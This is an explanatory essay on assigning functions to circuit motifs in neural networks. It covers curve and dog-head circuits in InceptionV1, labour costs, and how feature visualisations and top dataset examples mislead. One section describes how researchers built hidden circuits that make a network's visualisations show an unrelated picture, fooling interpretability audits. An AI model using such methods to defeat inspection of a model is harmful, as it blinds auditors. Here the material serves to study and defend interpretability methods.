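# Assigning functions to circuit motifs in neural networks without heavy human labour

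## What a circuit motif is, and what it means to give it a function

A circuit motif is an abstract pattern of connections that recurs in different places inside neural networks. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, took the term from systems biology and introduced it to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Assigning a function to a motif means saying what a network achieves by connecting its parts in that way.

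People have done most of this work by hand. Olah and colleagues drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, and still thought they had "only scratched the surface" of a single image classifier. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out that large language models contain millions of neurons, and probably many more features than neurons. There aren't enough people to study models of that size by hand, so researchers want to automate as much of the work as possible.

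### Units, features and circuits

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. A unit is one neuron or, in many image networks, one channel, meaning a single detector that the network applies at every position in the image. For each input a unit produces a number, its activation. In the simplest case it multiplies the activations of units in the previous layer by weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if that is positive and zero if it is not:

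a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The earlier unit excites the later one if the weight between them is positive, and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights and biases, so nobody knows in advance what any of them are for.

InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, contains a unit that detects cars using earlier units that respond to windows and wheels. Its weights are arranged so that windows excite it at the top of its field of view and wheels excite it at the bottom. In a made-up example that ignores position, the window and wheel units each output 1 when their object is present, both weights are 2, and the bias is −3. With windows and wheels together, the car unit outputs 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. With only one of them, the sum is −1 and the output is zero, so the unit computes a logical AND. If only the bias changes, to −1, either object alone gives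 1 and both together give 3. The unit then computes something much closer to OR, even though a drawing of the connections would look the same.

Windows, wheels and cars are features here, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. A single unit can represent a feature, and so can a combination of units, which researchers often call a direction. Olah and colleagues count any scalar function of the input as a feature, but call a feature "meaningful" only if it responds to something one can articulate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it.

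A circuit is a subgraph of the network, consisting of features and the weighted connections between them. The two earlier units, the car unit and the weights that join them form a very small circuit. In work on language models, the nodes are sometimes much larger components. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that account for a whole task, over a dataset of examples, from circuits that account for the output on a single prompt.

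To find out what a unit responds to, researchers mostly use dataset examples and feature visualisations. Dataset examples are real inputs from a dataset that make the unit respond strongly. A feature visualisation is an artificial image, made by starting from random noise and using derivatives to adjust the pixels step by step until the unit responds strongly. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), optimising an image helps to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause, while a dataset offers variety and lets researchers look at weak responses as well as strong ones. Researchers who study language models also use "feature visualisation" for a display of text excerpts, which are really dataset examples.

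### Why single units are hard to read

The car example is simple because each unit in it has one meaning. Many units are polysemantic, which means they have several. For example, one unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these have in common.

Polysemantic units mainly make it harder to interpret connections. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight covers 25 possible connections between meanings. A large positive weight might be there because the later unit uses information about cat faces or because it uses information about car fronts, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

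The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading them over shared units. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over a number of units that mainly detect dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected another clean car unit there. This saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because a later layer can still recover which of them was present. There is also room for many features, because although a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

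*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks and compared the results with real ones. The same layer could contain both monosemantic and polysemantic units, as in real models. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic units rises with depth, while in language models, units in the early layers are often extremely polysemantic. These findings are consistent with superposition but don't prove it. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic units formed even though there were enough units for every feature to have its own.

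### Tools for separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing at one place in a model. Researchers run the model on a large body of data and record the activations there, a list of numbers h. An encoder turns h into a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

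where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having too much active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is then a candidate feature, and many of these respond to one recognisable thing where the original units responded to several. Barez and colleagues advise against calling them the model's true features. A different decomposition may reconstruct the activations just as well and give a different set.

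A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the layer produced it, so finding circuits requires something more. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that a typical autoencoder feature combines extremely many units, each with its own nonlinearity (the cut-off at zero in the formula above). As a result, circuits between such features either grow too large to handle or mix what holds for one input with what holds in general. The paper's solution is the transcoder, which is trained to stand in for a multilayer perceptron (MLP). MLPs are the blocks that contain the ordinary units in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and learns to reproduce its output through a wider set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The link between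 two transcoder features can then be separated into a part fixed by the weights and a part that depends on the input. In language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

An attribution graph records which features influenced other features and the output on one input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders and adding a correction for the transcoders' errors. They also fix the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, at their values from the original run. The strength of each arrow in the graph is then the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. One of their prompts introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics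 Group" and stops after the first letter of its acronym, and the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows paths from features for each of the last three words, through features that promote the matching initials, to the output. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features that play the same role into supernodes, largely by hand. Ameisen and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis, because the transcoders may produce the same activations as the model through a different mechanism.

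### Two senses of "motif"

The motifs of Olah and colleagues are patterns in circuits whose nodes already have meanings. They name three: equivariance, unioning over cases, and superposition. In equivariance, a family of units detects the same thing in different orientations, and the weights rotate with the orientation, as in the curve detectors in InceptionV1. In unioning over cases, a network handles two versions of something in separate pathways, such as left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and then merges the pathways into a unit that responds to either. Superposition is a recurring pattern that one would like to recognise, but it is also a large part of why other patterns are hard to see.

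Systems biologists had been using the word more narrowly. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs*, defined motifs as patterns of interconnection that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. These are small arrangements of nodes and arrows, or "wiring patterns", and the definition ignores what the nodes stand for. Three nodes can be connected in 13 such ways. The best known is the feed-forward loop, in which X acts on Y, Y acts on Z, and X also acts on Z directly. Milo and colleagues found it among the genes of a bacterium and yeast, and among the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

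A program can search for wiring patterns without knowing anything about the nodes, which saves labour. Unioning over cases is harder to search for, because one has to know that the two pathways detect versions of the same thing. Wiring patterns also don't distinguish AND from OR, which had identical arrows in the car unit example.

Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might in the long run matter more than individual circuits, because understanding one motif helps researchers wherever it occurs. But they first wanted a solid foundation of well-understood circuits. Three years later, Olah still hoped motifs would prove this important, but reported that heavy superposition had made similar structure much harder to find in language models. Most of his examples still came from vision models.

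### Three claims about function

Someone who says that a circuit "detects cars" may be making any of three claims. A response claim is about what each node responds to, for instance that one unit responds to windows, another to wheels and a third to cars. A computation claim is about what the subgraph does with its inputs, for instance that the car unit needs windows above and wheels below at the same time. A use claim is about what the model uses the result for, such as choosing the label "sports car". Each claim needs separate evidence.

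It is easy to infer the wrong computation from a unit's responses. In the made-up example, the car unit responds most strongly to windows and wheels together whether it computes AND or OR, so its strongest dataset examples would be photographs of cars either way. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at the weaker responses, or at the weights and the bias. Olah describes a related mistake. If a layer contains detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes but nothing yet that combines them, a simple classifier trained on that layer's activations will still predict dog heads very accurately, and a researcher could easily conclude that the layer already has a dog-head detector.

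Knowing what a feature responds to does not reveal how the model uses it on a particular prompt. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Someone who read only their dataset examples would label them "the word digital", which would be a correct response claim, but on this prompt the word matters only because it starts with D. Knowing what a feature promotes also does not reveal when it is active. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that a model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features that promote the same word were active in different contexts.

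A computation claim can also be correct without showing whether the model uses the subgraph. Models often have several routes to the same behaviour, so the behaviour may be the same without that subgraph. Supporting a use claim requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see what changes. Barez and colleagues ask whether the behaviour disappears when the part is off (necessity), whether the part can produce the behaviour alone (sufficiency), and whether other behaviours stay the same (specificity).

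A claim about a motif's function needs more evidence, because it has to hold everywhere the pattern occurs. Milo and colleagues suggested that "one possible function" of a feed-forward loop is to switch its output on only when the input persists and to switch it off quickly when the input stops. Counting the loops did not establish this computation claim. It was plausible in the worm because many of the loops begin at sensory neurons, which may well need to ignore brief fluctuations in a noisy environment.

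## Assigning a function by hand, and what it costs

A team at OpenAI assigned a function by hand to a family of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They concluded that each unit detects curves in a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for this and recommended using the same seven to check other units. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then ran many of the tests in detail in *Curve Detectors* (2020). This work is no longer recent, but researchers who trace circuits in language models still do several of its steps by hand.

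### Testing the units with pictures

The team began with feature visualisations. For all ten units, optimisation produced pictures of curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewards variety to check whether a unit responded equally well to something else. This is good evidence that curves cause the response, but weaker evidence of how the units behave on ordinary images, where activations are usually much lower.

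For that, the researchers used dataset examples. They focused on one unit, 3b:379, because the work was laborious. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only those images might call it a clock detector. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, covering the whole range from strong activation to strong inhibition, without seeing the activations. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images without a curve. The labels matched the activations well, especially where activation was strongest.

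But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and by how often it occurs. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised which earlier units had driven the response, many of the remaining images turned out to contain faint curves. Cammarata had found these hard to judge because, after hundreds of curves, he was seeing afterimages. The explanation is plausible, but the check isn't fully independent, because the visualisation draws on earlier line and curve detectors and will tend to show lines and curves.

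Drawn curves let the researchers vary one property at a time. Simple line drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and filling made little difference, and angles gave weaker responses the less they resembled a curve. The drawings also exposed flaws in the units, which respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations and whose activation can shift by several standard deviations after a barely visible change to a drawing.

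To check that the ten units form one family, the team rotated images that activate one detector. As that detector's activation fell, the next one's rose, and together the ten units covered most of the circle. Units that respond to two orientations partly fill the few remaining gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found more curve detectors. It also found that some units nobody had been able to interpret help represent interpretable features.

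### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

These four arguments need pictures, and they mostly support response claims. The other three rest on connections.

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors. The connection from one of these to a detector in mixed3b is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the two units have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The later unit therefore becomes active when the earlier one responds at many points along the curve. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. One can read this computation claim directly from the weights, although Olah and colleagues also found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

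Next, the team looked at which later units use the curve detectors and found detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which involve curves. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same arrangement of weights turns small curves into a small circle in one layer and large curves into a large circle in a later one. This shows what the next layers receive from the curve detectors, but not how much the network's final answer depends on them.

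Finally, the researchers built their own curve detectors. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the hand-built detectors with the originals on synthetic curves and reports similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The team's account of the algorithm was therefore complete enough to produce the behaviour. The comparison used only curves, so it can't rule out that the original units also do something else.

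Language models can now do some of this weight-setting. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the model Astra wrote the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier in a single reply, without tools or access to the images. Its networks for digits rotated by a quarter turn averaged 49% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. A network of the same architecture trained on upright digits reaches 96.7%. Writing weights works best when there is an explicit program to translate, and a researcher must first understand a curve circuit to have something close to one.

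The arguments from connections also depend indirectly on pictures. A curve of positive weights means little until one knows that the unit at the other end detects curves. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the instructions make no sense until one names the stored values, and it uses feature visualisations as the names. The first layer is an exception because its weights connect directly to the colours of the pixels.

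For more abstract units, however, evidence from connections can take less work to gather. Testing a dog-head detector with synthetic images requires a three-dimensional model of a dog, whereas Olah and colleagues found arguments from connections as easy to apply as they were for less abstract units.

### Reading a motif off the dog-head pathways

The team had to label the units in a circuit spanning four layers of InceptionV1 before anyone could see its motif, "unioning over cases". Olah's talk describes a unit whose dataset examples show dog heads. Those examples would also fit a detector for snouts, or for a kind of fur that occurs only on heads. The feature visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, so "dog head" was the better label.

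With labels in place, Olah and colleagues could follow the left-facing and right-facing pathways through three layers. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them before they merge. The positions of the weights fit this interpretation. Units for a head with a neck receive excitation from heads only on the appropriate side. At the final step, the excitatory regions extend in opposite directions, so the snouts end up in the same place. The weights from the left-facing and right-facing units are mirror images.

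Without the labels, the circuit is two groups of units with negative weights between them and positive weights to a shared target. A network that detects cats and cars separately and then feeds both into a polysemantic unit could have the same structure. Calling the pattern a union over cases assumes that the two pathways detect the same parts in opposite orientations, and that the final units detect the whole in both. The labels also have to be specific enough to include orientation. If someone had labelled the units in both pathways "dog head", no one could have recognised the motif from the labels.

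Some evidence suggests that the network uses these pathways. When the team removed the unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This suggests that the network uses that unit, but it doesn't isolate what the merging step contributes. The circuit also has more direct routes from parts of the head to the later head detectors, so the two-pathway account is a simplification. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features for left-facing and right-facing animals in the same network, so the left-right distinction doesn't depend on studying single units.

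### How the labour grows

Most of this work appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The plan was to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 distinct units one by one. The series sorts all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, though some got only a few minutes of attention. Two families with their own articles, the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors, contain 25 units between them. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 units quite well, including about 80% of early vision. Olah and colleagues reported "thousands of hours" of work, which is very roughly an hour or more for each of those 3,000 units.

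The time needed varies widely around the average. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They had understood the basics at first glance, and software could display a unit's feature visualisation and dataset examples within seconds. Most of the time went into checking and refining the first impression. How long a label takes therefore depends heavily on how much evidence one wants for it.

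The work of labelling grows with the number of units, but the work of reading weights grows with the number of connections, which rises faster. If two neighbouring layers have 300 units each, there are 600 units to label but 300 × 300 = 90,000 pairs of units, and with 5×5 grids each pair has 25 weights. Doubling the width of both layers doubles the labelling and quadruples the number of pairs. Voss and colleagues dealt with this by looking mainly at the largest weights. They left many small ones unread and didn't know how much of the explanation those weights contained.

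Motifs can reduce this second kind of labour. Once researchers recognise ten units as rotated copies of one detector, they can study one pattern of weights instead of ten. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, a feature the researchers hadn't expected. By factorising the incoming weights, they reduced the main connections to two groups of earlier units, one for fine patterns and one for coarse, placed on opposite sides. But researchers still have to find the families, which Olah and colleagues describe as quite a bit of work, and the shared pattern may hide exceptions in individual units.

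### The manual step in circuit tracing

Language models require much more of both kinds of labour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. At one minute per feature, labelling them all would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. In practice, researchers label the features that matter in the attribution graph they are studying, but even a pruned graph often has tens of thousands of edges.

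One of the prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A researcher reads text excerpts for the active features, labels them, and groups them into supernodes such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Labels can carry over between prompts, but researchers often have to redo the grouping. For instance, one of the Texas features responds to text about Texas law and government, and the legal part might matter more on another prompt.

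Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their output weights or their connections in the graph. None of these methods covered all the groupings they needed. They sometimes started from machine-written feature labels but generally found human labels more reliable. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes the usual workflow as inspecting activations across many examples, grouping features by intuition, and revising the groups by trial and error.

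*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) says that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours, citing Lindsey and colleagues. But Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours when the method works, and that validation can take longer. The article on probe prompting cites a similar figure of about two hours for an experienced person, and Anthropic reported a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

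At one to two hours each, 1,000 graphs would take one person 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or 25 to 50 forty-hour weeks, before any validation. Patel and colleagues had a language model annotate that many for cents each. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, producing 1,000 useful explanations by hand would take about 4,000 graphs, and 4,000 to 8,000 hours if the failures took as long as the successes. Researchers can already produce graphs faster than they can read them. When Anthropic released its tracing tools in 2025, it included graphs that its own team had not yet analysed.

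## Where feature visualisations and dataset examples mislead

Labels for units and features come mostly from feature visualisations and dataset examples. Both concentrate on the inputs that make a unit respond most strongly, which may not tell us much about how the unit behaves on other inputs. A person or a language model working from this evidence can therefore mislabel the unit, and anyone who relies on the wrong label to interpret a connection to that unit will probably misinterpret the connection too.

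### How optimisation produces a picture

Starting from random noise, the optimisation moves the pixels in whichever direction most increases

a(x) − λR(x)

where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation (for a channel, the average over all positions), R(x) is a penalty on unnatural-looking images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty matters because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers to adjust, and maximising the activation alone does not keep the image close to real photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show that without the penalty, the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Layers that skip or pool positions seem to be part of the cause, because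 they leave checkerboard patterns in the derivatives.

Researchers can suppress the noise in several ways. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate and scale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. They can also restrict the search with a second model that has learned what real images look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second model. Stronger constraints bring the picture closer to the network's usual inputs, but they also bring back the misleading correlations that optimisation was supposed to remove.

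The picture also depends on where the search starts, when it stops, and how the program represents the image. A clean picture may still show only part of what a unit responds to. For one unit in InceptionV1, a single optimised image contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. Its dataset examples included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

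### Networks built to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to what it does on photographs. They built a small circuit into InceptionV1 for this purpose. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from the visualisation process, and three further units:

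B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. If k is 100, D is 3 and F is 8, then on a photograph B is 0, C is 8, and A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During optimisation E is 0, so C is 0, B is 3, and A behaves like the doughnut unit. The visualisation program therefore follows the derivatives of the doughnut unit from the first step and draws a doughnut.

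This works because visualisations look unlike photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture, and the classifier told them apart with 99.49% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues used copies of the circuit to shuffle the visualisations of the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace D with a unit whose weights contained a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa.

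Their second method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers therefore added components with a bias so negative that they stay at zero on natural images and switch on only during optimisation. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, these components gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

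Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, so neither shows that visualisations of ordinary networks are wrong. The methods matter most to an outside auditor who can't trust the developer. The first method leaves traces, since units D and F keep their original visualisations, and a researcher who read the weights into A would find the classifier and the doughnut unit.

However, reading a whole circuit doesn't remove the problem. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) retrained image classifiers to change both a layer's feature visualisations and its top dataset examples, while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. They then extracted circuits by estimating how much each group of weights contributes to a chosen unit and keeping the largest contributors. These circuits were fairly robust. In the one they drew,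 at least half of the channels shown in each earlier layer stayed the same.

A second kind of retraining, aimed at the circuits themselves, did change them. The new diagrams shared few channels with the old ones, although both looked plausible, the chosen unit kept a similar visualisation and the network remained about as accurate. But the new circuits reproduced the unit's activations about as well as the old ones had, so the retraining may have changed how the network computes the result as well as how the circuit looks. In that case, the new diagram could be a fair description of a different mechanism. Either way, two networks that behave almost identically can give a researcher different circuits to interpret.

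### Visualisations in ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1, using its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the cat unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the activations from two images and rescaled it so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is the typical similarity of two from different classes. For ten randomly chosen classes, the visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many layers, a picture optimised for cats was therefore no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza would be. An ordinary change of dataset doesn't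 seem to explain this. The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained none of the network's classes, and same-class photographs were still much more similar to each other through most of the network.

They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which I think is too strong if it covers every use of the visualisations. Photographs of cats often also share sofas, lawns and lighting. A picture optimised for one unit leaves most of that out, so it could score lower even if all its cat features were right. This explanation is less convincing for scores near 0 in the middle layers, where many units respond to parts of objects. The test also covered only units in the last layer, and hidden units such as the curve detectors could give a different result.

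### What the extremes of a function leave open

Better optimisation can't remove every problem, because you can know where a function is highest and still know little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this as a theorem. They treat a unit as a function f from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. The visualisation gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The user must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

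A user who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that f is a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same two images and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The same holds if the user knows that f is monotonic or piecewise linear. Users also can't be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

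A made-up example with two pixels, p and q, shows why. Compare these units:

f = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − q)
g = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − q)

Units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when pixel p is bright and pixel q is dark, and their minimum of 0 when p is dark and q is bright. Their visualisations are therefore identical. But if both pixels are bright, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. We can't tell from the optimised images that f mostly detects a bright p and g mostly detects a dark q.

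A user can predict f(x) exactly when f is constant or a linear function of a single number. If the user knows a low enough limit on how quickly f can change, they can also tell which extreme f(x) is closer to. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range instead of half.

The theorem assumes that the user sees only the two extremes, and neither weaker responses nor weights. It also requires the prediction to hold for every possible image, including noise that no camera would produce. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't establish how often training produces units that would fool a user. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but note that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

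Circuit researchers usually have more evidence than the theorem assumes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The evidence for the curve detectors also included dataset examples that activated them more weakly, their responses to drawn curves, and their weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining methods and using visualisations to explore hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

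### How well people predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the pictures help in practice. They showed people two photographs, one that activates a unit in InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strongly activating one. As a guide, participants saw nine other images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The 18 images were either all optimised or all photographs.

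The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs, and they answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Without reference images they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the optimised images were clearly useful. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap between optimised images and photographs was larger, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

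Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right. But the task doesn't test whether optimisation separates causes from correlations, which is the main argument for using it. If a unit responds to snouts and all its top examples show dogs, a participant who believes it detects dogs will still choose the right photograph.

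In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well feature visualisations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to snouts, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy with a visible snout.

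Fifty people took part in each condition. They were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with feature visualisations. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave almost the same result as visualisations alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time.

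These results count against the claim that optimised images give people a special insight into causes. The images may still contain such information, because a fixed square is a crude intervention that may cover several features at once or only part of one. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Still, the two researchers who designed the task were only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort or experience probably doesn't explain the results.

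### Larger models and weaker responses

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units and so less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task of choosing between two photographs. They compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about one million to 400 million images. They randomly selected 84 units from each model, and thirty people judged each unit.

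With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine. People scored slightly lower on some newer designs. Larger models were no easier to interpret within the range tested, but the study didn't include the largest vision models of its time, one of which had 22 billion parameters, so models of that size might still be easier.

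The more serious problem appeared when the researchers made the task harder for two of the models by taking the test photographs from slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, while keeping the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply, and with optimised references it dropped almost to chance. The units that were easiest to interpret at the extremes did not reliably remain the easiest. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the weaker responses didn't appear to be a separate mode of behaviour, which would have made the test unfair.

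This matters for circuits because units are often only weakly active, as Cammarata's curve detector was. A label based on the images that activate a unit most strongly could be correct for those images but fail to predict most of what the unit passes on to later layers. Checking labels with people is also expensive. The researchers estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 their way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

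Some weaknesses of optimised images may be fixable. One of the nine models had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and its visualisations were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary version, although photographs still helped far more. Another approach, magnitude-constrained optimisation (Fel et al., 2023), fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at a level typical of photographs and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. This should keep the result closer to natural images, but the method still searches for a maximum, so the theorem applies to it too.

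### Examples that change with the dataset

Real inputs can't be unnatural in the way optimised ones can, but the top examples depend on which inputs the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can mislead researchers studying BERT, an earlier language model. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the model's last layer, treated each number as a neuron, and looked for the ten sentences that activated that neuron most.

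The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear and apparently well-supported label for the neuron.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators agreed that 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons contained a pattern, compared with 14% of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did.

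Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this through the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the 768-dimensional space, so the sentences furthest along a direction lie in a different part of the space for each dataset. BERT also puts sentences with similar meanings close together, so the furthest sentences in a dataset will often resemble one another even if the direction doesn't represent what they have in common. Annotators contributed to the illusion too. Some found patterns much more readily than others, and they disagreed about 38% of the random sets.

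Some neurons did have a consistent relationship to certain words, but it would be hard to notice in the ten strongest examples. For 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and almost never in all four.

The illusion may be weaker for units inside an MLP, and for transcoder features, which are zero on most inputs, than for the numbers in BERT's last layer. But a milder version can occur in vision models. The curve detector had clocks among its top images, and a dataset without clocks would have suggested a different label. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. For a circuit, that means checking the labels on inputs unlike those that first suggested them, and at moderate activations as well as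 the highest.

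## Labelling single units and features by machine

A program can do the first manual step, in which a person looks at the inputs that activate a unit and writes down what they have in common. The program takes those inputs and their activations and returns a short description, usually with a score for how well the description predicts the activations on other inputs. Most of these programs start from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, so they inherit the bias of those examples. The earliest programs were also limited to descriptions from a fixed list.

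### Matching units to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated labelling as a matching problem. They combined several datasets into one, called Broden, in which people had marked where colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes appear. For each unit, the program finds the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It marks every pixel above that level and compares the marked region M with the region L that people had marked for each of 1,197 concepts:

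IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

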